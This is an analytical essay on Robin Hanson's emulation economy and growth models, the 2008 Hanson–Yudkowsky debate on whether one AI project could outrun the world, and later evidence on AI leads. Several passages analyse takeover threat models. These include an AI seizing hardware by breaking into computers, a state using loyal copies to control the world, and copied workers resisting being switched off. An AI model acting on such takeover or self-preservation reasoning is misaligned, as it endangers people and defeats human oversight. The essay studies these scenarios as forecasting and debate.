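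Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose an upload can make ten copies to try ten risky business ideas, and nine will probably go bankrupt and be switched off. Many people would refuse because they would see this as nine deaths. Others would compare it to getting so drunk at a party that they forgot the evening, since only the nine copies' memories since the split would be lost. Hanson expected people with the second attitude to become far more common.

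Hanson took some comfort from this, because minds selected for accepting such lives would think them worth living. That is only partly reassuring, since selection favours people who agree to be copied, and they may agree because they are brave, obedient or bad at predicting how they will feel. The original also decides before the split, and one of the two who wake up afterwards is left with the debt.

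### A body seven millimetres tall

A computer can run a model of a brain at different speeds, and Hanson asked what kind of body would suit a fast one. Small bodies can move their limbs more quickly, as a mouse does compared with an elephant. If halving a limb's length doubles how fast it can swing, a body 1/260 of human height, or about 7 millimetres tall, can keep up with a mind running 260 times as fast as ours.

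His calculation assumed that running a brain at ordinary speed takes 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second and 10<sup>15</sup> bits of fast memory. That instruction rate is ten times Moravec's later figure for the brain and a twentieth of Kurzweil's from 2001. The calculation also assumed that Drexler's mechanical computers, built from molecule-sized parts, would work as designed. A brain running on them would fit inside the tiny skull and use about 16 watts.

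Hanson said such people would glow like Tinkerbell. A body that size has about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, so to get rid of 16 watts by radiation alone it would have to be at roughly 1,500°C, which is hot enough to glow. Because of this heat, he suggested that they might live underwater. He also imagined billions of them in one high-rise building, if it had enough power and cooling. Each billion would need 16 gigawatts, the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors.

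The illustration depends almost entirely on Drexler's hardware. At 260 times human speed, the brain would perform 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> instructions a second. To do that on 16 watts, it would have to use about 1/90,000 as much energy per operation as a good home graphics card did in 2025. But the wage argument doesn't depend on small bodies or high speeds. A copy running at ordinary speed in a warehouse full of computers would compete with a human lawyer just as well, if the electricity were cheap enough.

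### Machines as helpers, then as replacements

Wages have mostly risen for two centuries as machines have spread. Hanson's 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses a mathematical model to explain why future machines could lower them. The paper covers any machine able to replace a worker, whether or not it was copied from a human brain.

Software that does a builder's accounts makes her more valuable, because she can take on more houses, but a robot that lays bricks competes with her. As long as computers do only the few jobs they are best at, the gain in workers' value is the larger effect and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, competition outweighs that gain and wages fall.

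The model gives total production, Y, as

Y = A L<sup>α</sup> K<sup>β</sup> M<sup>γ</sup>

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines that can do the same work, and at first nobody buys any of those machines because they cost more than a person.

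In steady growth, the economy's growth rate is

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the yearly improvement in technology (1 percent), h is human population growth (1.5 percent) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35 percent a year, which halves them every two years). These numbers give 4.3 percent a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years.

When machines become cheap enough to replace people, labour's share of 0.25 moves to computers, raising theirs to 0.27. The top of the fraction rises from 2.1 to 10.4 percent, because a quarter of production no longer depends on a population that grows by 1.5 percent a year. The bottom falls from 0.48 to 0.23, because firms can now spend their profits on manufacturing more workers. The growth rate becomes 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

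Competition forces the wage down to the cost of keeping a machine that does the same job, so the wage halves every two years along with computer prices. Meanwhile, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. A human who owns a fixed fraction of the world's capital sees her income double every 18 months, but one who owns nothing soon can't buy food.

Hanson also tried a version in which computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. If the human advantage is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way through this order as in one a quarter of the way through, machines could still go from doing 25 percent of all jobs to 75 percent in only four years, given fast growth in the meantime.

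Customers' tastes could make a large difference, because people might pay extra for a human nurse or violinist. If such jobs keep a share of only 0.05, growth slows a little, to a doubling every 27 months, but human wages rise with the whole economy. The model therefore predicts poverty for human workers only if customers care little whether a person did the work.

The 45 percent figure also depends on computers continuing to get cheaper at the same rate. If prices halved every four years, the same equation would give about 25 percent, which is still far beyond anything in history. Hanson called his estimates conservative because he mostly left out how faster growth might speed up invention. When he included it, cutting labour's share from 0.25 to 0.241 reduced the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. That change in labour's share is too small for statisticians to measure, so the model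 isn't a good guide to how fast the economy would grow, though its prediction that growth would speed up is more believable.

### Could growth speed up a hundredfold again?

Hanson looked for support in estimates of population and production going back two million years. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, written in 1998 and revised in 2000, combines these estimates. He found they fit three periods of steady exponential growth, and he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

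| Period | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed compared with the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | unknown |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 140 times |

If growth sped up again by one of the same three factors, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson worked through a case in which the speedup first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

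He suggested that each new way of growing needs an economy of a certain size before it can start. Farming villages could not have supported a network of scientific journals, for example. We can't tell from the pattern what would cause the next jump, but he thought machines that replace human workers were a good candidate.

The data can't support such a precise forecast. Hanson's preferred formula, which lets one period blend slowly into the next, had an average error of 1.7 percent. A simpler formula that adds four exponentials had an error of 1.8 percent, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Hanson gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June 1998. In the December 2000 version of the paper, he wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years", but said the evidence suggests this only weakly.

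The preferred formula also did worse on Hanson's own test. He fitted both formulas to the data up to 1900 and used each to predict growth in the twentieth century, when world production grew 37-fold. The simpler formula predicted 35-fold growth, and the preferred one predicted 22-fold. The preferred formula also implies that by its crossover date of 2020 the economy should be growing by about 5.5 percent a year and speeding up. World production doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year.

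Estimates of the Stone Age economy are little more than guesses about population. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had modelled the same history with far more mathematics concluded that the data are "so bad" that elaborate methods may add little to ordinary argument. Even with perfect data, two or three past jumps would be a very small sample. Still, growth has accelerated enormously at least twice, so nobody can rule out another acceleration just because it would be unlike anything in living memory.

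### What *The Age of Em* adds

*The Age of Em* expands the essay into a description of a whole society, including its cooling pipes and swear words. Hanson assumes that emulations arrive about a century from now, that nobody can yet take their minds apart and recombine them, and that governments regulate them lightly. In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis will be usefully informative about at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent without that condition.

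Most of the new material is about how people would live once copying was routine. In the 2012 talk, which covers much of the same ground, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers an easy life of working two hours a day. Every morning someone makes a thousand copies of him. Each copy spends two hours on a different job, and then all but one are switched off. The survivor has the rest of the day free. But about 99 percent of the hours lived by all the copies combined are spent working.

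An emulation could retire cheaply by running slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, it needs about a thousandth of the hardware, so the interest on a small amount of savings would support it indefinitely. In Alexander's version, a year at full speed costs $100. A retired emulation with $10 in the bank earns 10 cents a year in interest, which pays for a thousandth of that speed. It would experience one week about every twenty years, and would depend on the data centre surviving that long.

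Speed would also divide society into classes. A firm could avoid meetings among its top 21 managers by replacing them with one person running 21 times as fast. But fast minds would have to live close together to talk without a noticeable delay. Someone at ordinary speed can hold a virtual meeting with anyone on Earth without noticing one, but for a mind 256 times as fast the limit is about 60 kilometres. Hanson therefore expected a few enormous cities, with the fastest and richest at the centre.

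Hanson thought most of the trillions of emulations might be copies of only about 300 people. All the copies of one person would form a clan, which could borrow money, elect representatives and answer for its members' crimes. Ordinary humans would live on their investments, and he hoped the emulations would leave them in peace for the same reasons that workers today don't rob retirees. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but the fastest emulations would experience thousands of years in that time.

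The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, complained on the blog Econlib (2016) that the book tacitly assumes emulations are as human as we are. He cited how little it says about biological humans in the same period. Hanson treated this as a complaint about language and emphasis. Hanson is right about wages, because a copy that drafts good contracts will undercut a lawyer whether or not it feels anything. If copies feel nothing, however, his claim that most people in this world would be fairly content is false, because nearly all of those he counts as people would be copies.

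### Would they stay human?

Alexander recommended the book warmly but thought it wasn't strange enough. Hanson's emulations fall in love and take holidays, but the competition that makes them poor would also reward anyone who altered them. An employer could give a simulated brain the equivalent of a stimulant all day, with no body to suffer the side effects. A programmer who found the brain's reward centre could make a worker enjoy only its current task. Alexander expected this to end in an economy of creatures that no longer want anything except to work, and he couldn't see why it would matter whether they were conscious.

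Hanson replied in a blog post, *Alexander on Age of Em*, that he thought Alexander undervalued people who love their work, and pointed out that Alexander himself wrote an enormous amount while holding a demanding medical job. He also doubted that crude alterations to minds would be profitable. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and love helps people form useful relationships. Human traits survived because they were useful, so he thought employers would do better to adapt them than to remove them.

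That is a good argument about the first few years but, as one of Hanson's readers replied, even a small alteration can spread. If someone finds a way to do the same work with 10 percent less computing, that version can take over an industry, and the inventor can collect a fee on every copy. After a hundred such improvements, the workers might have little in common with the people they came from. Hanson offered no assurance about the long term. His 1994 essay predicts that selection will remove pleasures that don't pay for themselves, which is a reason to side with Alexander.

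### Which came first?

Alexander's other objection was that designed AI would arrive before emulations and make the scenario irrelevant. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At a steady pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys in which hundreds of researchers gave much earlier dates, and had based his own date for emulation on articles by enthusiasts without asking any neuroscientists. He also pointed out that engineers have usually built machines of a new design, such as aeroplanes with wings that don't flap, before they could copy the animal version.

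Hanson mostly did not address this objection in his reply to the review. He called the likelihood of his scenario a side topic and said he had less expertise on it than on the scenario's consequences.

Progress since then strongly favours Alexander. By 2026, language models could draft contracts, write working software and hold long conversations on almost any subject. They can't do every human job, and they are least useful for manual work, but no emulation can do any human job. A footnote in *If Uploads Come First* now looks more accurate than the essay's main premise. In it, Hanson wrote that the computers of 1994 might already be powerful enough for a slow AI that avoided the physical world, such as an AI contract lawyer.

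Hanson was partly right, however, that people would get their first artificial minds without knowing how minds work. Engineers train language models with a fairly simple learning procedure, but they still can't explain in detail how the resulting networks work. Hanson assumed that copying a brain was the only way to avoid the difficulty of designing a mind, but training turned out to be another, and it needed text and computers rather than a brain scanner.

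Progress on Hanson's three requirements for emulation has been uneven. The largest supercomputers perform over 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, well above his figure for a brain, so computing is no longer the obstacle. Scanning is much further behind. In April 2025, after about nine years of work, a large American team published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

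The models of cells are probably the hardest part. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces all of its behaviour. More encouragingly, in 2024 researchers built a computer model from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, treating every neuron as the same simple kind of switch. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed. This supports Hanson's hope that crude models of the parts can capture some behaviour of the whole. But a reflex is much easier to reproduce than a memory or a professional skill, which may depend on the strength and chemistry of connections that a wiring diagram doesn't record.

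The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work, and that they would be useful mainly if a worldwide ban held AI back long enough for emulation technology to mature. It seems right that AI will arrive first, but "never" is harder to defend because nobody knows what an emulation would cost to run.

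In a 2023 blog post that prompted the reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expected the economy to start doubling every few months or faster at some point in the next few centuries. But he now named AI in general as the likely cause, with emulations as one form it might take. He has also argued in recent years that falling birth rates could nearly halt innovation before anyone builds a machine that can do every job.

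Much of the economics applies to any kind of AI. In the 2012 talk, Hanson attributed falling wages, a rapidly growing workforce and faster economic growth to any robot that people can copy, and only the clans, the romances and the workers who remember a childhood to copied humans in particular.

The wage argument changes for language models. Bob's copies earned $7,000 when they cost $5,000 to run, because Bob insisted on having $2,000 to spend. A language model doesn't require this extra pay, so competition could push the price of its work down to $5,000. If the price stayed higher, the difference would go to the company that owned the model. Hanson's growth model allows for this, since it works equally well whether machines repay their own debts or belong to someone. For most humans, that distinction would matter less than whether they owned any shares.

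## Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

One project could outrun everyone else if it did most of the work behind its own progress and improved faster than rivals could copy it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI project could meet those conditions in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. They disagreed mainly about whether growth would spread, rather than how fast it would be. Hanson thought his economy of copied minds might double every few weeks, but he expected the growth to spread across many firms that bought and learned from each other, while Yudkowsky expected it to stay inside one machine.

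### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often help make other tools, as a good lathe cuts the parts for a better one. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve each other unusually fast. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps the important improvements for its own toolmakers, round after round, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that only three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

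The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's research team in California. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including people who were designing better computer tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext (text with links, as on the web). Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century long before almost anyone else, and his skilled team was working on exactly the right tools. But those tools did not make the team dramatically productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

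Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled through time to see modern software. A useful tool depends on a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. One person can foresee the word processor, but many people are needed to work out how it should handle footnotes, Arabic script and a power cut. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should succeed if UberTool would fail.

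### Why Engelbart fell short

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but he thought this was because Engelbart's tools didn't improve the most important part of the work. A word processor makes it easier to move paragraphs around, but the writer's brain still has to come up with them. If typing and cutting take only a tenth as much of the effort as Engelbart supposed, a tool he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would raise their productivity by only 2 percent.

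Yudkowsky compared this with a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. A compiler can translate its own code and might run 50 percent faster as a result. But the new version makes the same improvements as the old one, only faster, so running it on its own code again brings no further speedup.

The gain shrinks further when a team relies on advances made elsewhere. Suppose a team invents something that makes its own researchers 50 percent more productive, but it produces only 1 percent of the advances it uses. The other 99 percent come from chipmakers, universities and other software companies, which continue at the same pace. The team's progress speeds up by 50 percent of 1 percent, or 0.5 percent, so it has little reason not to sell the invention. But if the team produced 80 percent of the advances itself, its progress would speed up by 40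 percent, and its next invention would arrive noticeably sooner.

Much of the dispute is about how high that percentage could go. Hanson thought it would stay low for any single project, because modern economies are so interdependent. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do research might raise it to nearly 100 percent.

### Owning the supply chain

Yudkowsky used molecular nanotechnology as a simpler case than AI. A software company buys its computers and electricity from other firms, and better software doesn't make either of them cheaper. But a molecular factory that could build solar cells and copies of itself from common materials would need few suppliers. Yudkowsky guessed that if somebody had sent a modern computer back to the Soviet Union in 1950, the Soviets could not have conquered the world with it, because they had no factories to make more. He thought they might have done so with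 a molecular factory and a library of designs for it.

He then gave several reasons to doubt that nanotechnology would produce a winner. Replication comes in degrees, so a machine might make a quarter of its own parts, then half, then 99 percent, while its owners still had to buy one expensive chip. If twenty-five countries were racing and sharing some of their results, none would suddenly find that another had finished. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials, others would have machines nearly as good, and they would also have their nuclear missiles.

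A country with replicators would still have to design weapons and get them to work. Yudkowsky thought *Nanosystems* was suitably cautious about everything except debugging, because Drexler assumed a broken part would fail immediately and visibly. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that nanotechnology might develop gradually, without giving anyone a sudden advantage. In that case, Drexler's leading force would never get the overwhelming lead his plan relied on.

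Yudkowsky thought the race would become much less stable once machines also did the research. Suppose several countries have nanotechnology, and one of them gets a working team of uploads a day before the others.

1. On molecular computers, the uploads think 10,000 times as fast as people. An hour gives them more than a year to work on improving themselves.
2. They raise their speed to 100,000 times. The next hour gives them about 11 years.
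3. They reach a million times human speed. The remaining 22 hours of their lead give them about 2,500 years.

If the first uploads arrive while computers are still slow, and run at a hundredth of human speed, a day's lead amounts to less than 15 minutes of human work. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody would gain much in that case. Hanson agreed that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in emulation when computers were already very cheap. Their disagreement about uploads was therefore partly about which technology would be ready last.

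### "Dreams of Autarky"

Hanson thought many futurists made the same mistake. During the debate he reposted parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means economic self-sufficiency). He wrote that space enthusiasts imagine colonies that supply almost all their own materials and energy, yet hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient town in Antarctica, which would be easier. Drexler imagined a factory in a box that did its own quality control and disposed of its own waste. Others imagine a single program with all of a person's general knowledge, or a small group that takes over the world using only its own discoveries.

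He suspected that these ideas appeal to us because our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. That explanation is hard to test, but his economic argument doesn't depend on it. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade become even more so because each can specialise.

In the comments, Hanson added that a group could automate much of its production and still import many of its parts. Yudkowsky replied that trade isn't always worth the trouble. He pointed out that an ordinary computer had its own general processor and graphics chip, and didn't send hard calculations to a distant specialist even though sending information was very cheap. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably both well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew which way future conditions would push them. The computer example now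 supports Hanson's side, because people send much of their computing to distant data centres full of specialised chips, for example when they use a chatbot.

### Would a lead leak?

Hanson listed more than a dozen conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when success depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when firms need each other's products, use the same standards or can see what their rivals are doing.

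Hanson explained past leads by how easily advances could spread. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes can't pass from one species to another. But farmers could copy their neighbours, and foreign manufacturers could copy British mills. Britain became much more powerful by industrialising first, but it never came close to controlling everyone else.

Hanson expected the same in a race to build emulations. Once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. The leader's success would attract enormous investment to its rivals, and Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

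Yudkowsky thought AIs would be more like humans and chimpanzees than like British and foreign mills. An AI stores what it learns in a form that suits its own design. Two programs that see the same apple each form their own concept of it, and neither can simply read the other's. In 2008, a programmer could get data for a new AI system, but nobody sold knowledge that another AI had already worked out. An AI could therefore improve its own code much more easily than sell the improvement to an AI with a different design. Biological humans could not use it at all, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a brain.

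### Cliffs and hockey sticks

Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect sudden jumps in ability, which would leave rivals little time to copy anything. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts, so a few final changes may have made an enormous difference. An AI might also suddenly gain much more hardware, by renting it or by breaking into badly defended computers. Yudkowsky imagined a program spreading to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took five million years to grow about fivefold.

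Self-improvement would magnify any such jump. The process dies out if each improvement leads to a smaller one and explodes if each leads to a larger one. Yudkowsky thought progress would be smooth and slow enough for people to follow only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

Hanson compared this to the "hockey-stick" forecasts in dot-com business plans, in which sales start slowly and then shoot upwards. An entrepreneur could argue that demand either fizzles or explodes in nearly all mathematical models, so a million-dollar investment has a reasonable chance of returning billions. Few such investments do, because people make the easiest improvements first and find the rest harder. Yudkowsky replied that no general law can rule out explosive growth, since Microsoft and Google exist.

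Hanson's comparison is a good reason to start out sceptical of any particular project, but nobody had observed a machine that could do its own research, so past investments are weak evidence of how one would perform. Yudkowsky's argument about coincidence also has a gap, because it assumes that improvement depends mainly on the AI's own thinking. If the AI must also wait for new chips or slow experiments, those delays could hold growth to a steady pace without any coincidence.

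The comparison with chimpanzees came up again in 2021, when Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano replied that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time and should find the easy ones early. Alexander imagines a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire a sales department. Sales jump as soon as it hires one, but few companies would leave such an easy gain unused.

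Alexander was persuaded not to give the chimpanzee comparison much weight. Christiano's reply makes a large jump from one simple change less likely, but it doesn't rule out jumps, because a company can look hard for an improvement and still miss it for years.

### An army of loyal copies

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, argued that one project could win even in the future Hanson expected. A project with a good emulation would no longer need to hire scarce human experts to improve it. It could make a million copies of its best engineer if it had enough hardware.

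Shulman described the project's progress with three quantities. Its knowledge, s, is the total number of researcher-years spent on improving the emulation. Its hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

and e rises as knowledge accumulates. If e doubles each time s doubles, knowledge grows exponentially. If e rises more slowly than that, growth falls behind an exponential, and if e rises faster, growth accelerates until something else limits it. In all three cases, a project that suddenly gets ten times as much hardware begins to learn ten times as fast. Shulman thought a government could simply hand over much of its country's computing power.

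He expected the copies to cooperate unusually well because they would start with the same aims. A state could scan only people it trusted, test copies to destruction, and regularly replace working copies with earlier versions whose loyalty it had already checked. The copies could then run its weapons, watch its population and take control of the rest of the world. This would create a singleton without anyone having designed an AI from scratch.

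Hanson replied that being good at making emulations doesn't automatically make a firm good at improving them. If a firm's copies do research, the firm gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. A rival with enough money could rent the same workers at the same price, so the firm's low production costs would not give it an advantage in research.

This is sound economics for a firm that rents out its copies, but Shulman was describing one that keeps them to itself. James Miller, an economist who also contributed to the debate, pointed out that rivals with good prospects could still borrow money to catch up. But without the leader's copies they would have to use human researchers, who might be too slow however much the rivals spent on them. Shulman suggested that the leader could pay its bills by secretly selling music and games made by its copies, or by winning over a few billionaires.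 He thought any major government that understood what was happening would take over the firm.

Hanson also doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and people who share an ideology split into factions. He thought a firm looking for profit would choose to copy people who were sane and good at well-paid jobs, not fanatics. His doubt about unity is reasonable for copies that live separate lives for years, but less so for copies that their owners replace every week.

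Shulman then used Hanson's own wage economy to argue against him. In Shulman's example, a data centre runs millions of copies of Alice, who all know one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob do the new work more cheaply, so the owner prepares to switch the Alices off.

1. If the Alices can resist, they have every reason to, and so do all the other copies who expect the same treatment. The human investors are likely to lose their property.
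2. If the Alices go quietly, somebody has a reliable way to make copies obey, even when it costs them their lives. A government could use the same method to build an obedient army.

In either case, Hanson's peaceful economy with human investors looks fragile. But the Alices might instead obey because courts and police that no single firm controls would stop them from resisting. That kind of obedience would not help one firm overthrow the courts. Hanson's economy therefore needs an authority that is strong enough to restrain millions of desperate copies and that nobody can capture by copying a few loyal officers.

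### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson answered both Shulman and Yudkowsky in a post called "Total Tech Wars". Every new technology benefits some people more than others, he wrote, so people can always describe it as a war. If each side believes the other is determined to win everything, each will keep its discoveries secret and spend all it can on getting ahead, and the belief will become true. Brain emulation was the most disruptive technology Hanson could foresee, but he didn't think this was enough to make it a total war. He pointed out that governments had wasted a lot of money on projects because they wrongly believed they had to win a technological race.

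About a week earlier, he had told Shulman that his comments on another post sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman replied that he wanted treaties with inspections, so that countries would not need to race. Miller feared that the United States and China would each take dangerous shortcuts, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was treating a fact about technology as if it were a choice about how to behave. He distinguished three possibilities.

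1. Progress is smooth enough that nobody can take over, even if everyone keeps secrets.
2. Progress is steeper. A leader who keeps secrets can pull ahead of everyone, but sharing keeps the competitors level.
3. Progress has cliffs. Even if everyone has shared everything until today, one further discovery gives somebody the option of taking over.

A self-fulfilling fear of war matters only in the second case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in that case and AI in the third. He also stressed that someone with the option of taking over need not use it to hurt anybody. Hanson accepted that the option might exist in principle but was still waiting for evidence that AI had such cliffs.

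Either man's advice could be dangerous if he is wrong about how AI will progress. If progress is fast but has no sudden jumps, talk of decisive leads could start a race that gives one project such a lead. If progress does come in sudden jumps, open sharing could bring dozens of careless projects close to one at the same time.

### What each side needs

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first to benefit from an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson said the result probably showed little. He thought the main issue was whether people still had a few very large discoveries to make about thinking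 in general, or many smaller ones.

Yudkowsky's conclusion that a designed AI could take over needs four premises.

1. A small number of discoveries, or a threshold that one project crosses first, makes an AI much more capable than its rivals.
2. The AI can then do most of the work of improving itself, using hardware it already has or can quickly get.
3. It improves faster than its rivals can copy it or reach the same point by themselves.
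4. It can turn its lead into control before anyone stops it.

Shulman's version replaces the first premise with a large number of loyal copies, so it can work even if progress consists of thousands of small insights, but it still needs the other three premises.

Hanson needs only one of these premises to be false, but it has to be false for every project and for as long as growth continues. If a hundred projects failed to pull ahead and one succeeded, his conclusion would be wrong even if his general picture of innovation were accurate. He doesn't need growth to be slow. He also doesn't need the leaders to be kind, because he relied on ordinary self-interest to discourage them from wrecking a world they traded with.

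### How leads have held up since

So far, information has leaked between AI companies much as Hanson expected. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became the first rival model to overtake it on the best-known public ranking of chatbots. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it.

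Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimated in late 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the gap at about a year, but it used different measures, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both gaps are small compared with humans' lead over chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned has held up badly. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design, and nearly every leading language model since has used some version of it. Companies can also train one model on another's answers. In 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 to make a small model follow instructions much as one of OpenAI's did, using 52,000 examples that OpenAI's model had written. Other researchers soon found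 that such models often copied the original's style better than its abilities, but even this partial copying was cheaper and easier than Yudkowsky had suggested.

AI companies don't control their supply chains either. In the mid-2020s, most of the best AI chips came from factories in Taiwan, which depended on machines that only one Dutch company could make. An AI that could write perfect software would still need more chips, unless it could do far more with the ones it had.

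Yudkowsky has done better than Hanson at predicting how AI would become highly capable. Hanson admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand, and expected AI to need a great deal of such material. Yudkowsky thought Cyc would be harmless even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games, and within three days it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could quickly overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task and that a general mind might need a great many such tools.

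Language models have since learned thousands of tasks with one fairly simple method, which favours Yudkowsky on this point. In 2021 he said that the AI of the 2010s had improved and generalised faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson, and he took this as a warning that reality could be more extreme than his predictions. But the improvement came largely from huge amounts of computing power and human writing, not from an AI rewriting its own code. Several companies also achieved it at about the same time, since a simple method that produces rapid progress can still be easy to copy.

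### Would research by AIs feed on itself?

The quantity to measure in Shulman's equation is r, the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and gradually slows when r is below 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought gave a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes.

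Even if r is above 1, the AIs might run short of computing power for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in 2025 using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their analysis, companies could fairly easily make up for scarce computing power with more research labour, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, they hardly could. Ten years of data on human researchers at four companies are not enough to show which version would apply to a million automated researchers.

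Public rankings can understate a lead because they include only the models that companies release. A company that kept its best AI for its own research, as UberTool kept its best tools, could be further ahead than anyone outside realised.

A lead that is harmless now could also become decisive if progress sped up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent more capable. If capability doubles every week, thirteen doublings fit into those three months, and the leader is more than 8,000 times as capable. The gap would stay small only if copying sped up along with research. The rivals' AIs could make that possible by doing the copying, but much of what leaks today does so because engineers change jobs or people publish papers, and neither is likely to happen fifty times as fast.

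## Would many powerful minds leave humans safe?

Having many powerful minds instead of one would not by itself make humans safe. The minds would need some reason to respect people's lives and property once people were no longer useful to them. Hanson thought they would have one, because everyone who lives and trades together depends on the same laws. His critics replied that the machines could keep the law among themselves and still rob the humans. Bostrom worried that competition might slowly remove everything people value, even if nobody broke a law.

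### Why short people don't kill tall people

In his 1994 essay on uploads, Hanson asks what would happen if the copies refused to repay their loans and took everything by force. He compares this to short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people.

1. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members acted together.
2. They rarely try, because some of their best friends belong to other groups, and because they fear what would follow. If short people kill the tall people tonight, somebody might kill the blond people next week.
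3. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners.
4. Humans should therefore let uploads live and work among them, and borrow and trade through the same institutions.
5. Humans who own a share of the growing economy can then live on the income, even if nobody needs their work.

Hanson warned against banishing uploads to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property, and he extended the warning to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. This counts against Moravec's plan, which sends the upgraded minds into space and taxes robot companies to support everyone else.

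The fear of being next deters people most when they can't tell where the killing would stop. Height is a matter of degree, so a short man can't be sure he is short enough to be spared. The line between biological humans and uploads is much sharper, so an upload who helped rob the humans might feel quite safe.

### When there is nothing left to trade

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman argued that self-interest restrains the strong only while the weak have something to offer. A cruel government may spare people because it can tax them or trade with them. Both reasons disappear once a person's work earns less than it costs to keep her alive, and somebody else may have a better use for the materials that support her. Shulman added that kinder motives would remain. He expected a leading power to first disarm everyone else, and to kill only those who might catch up.

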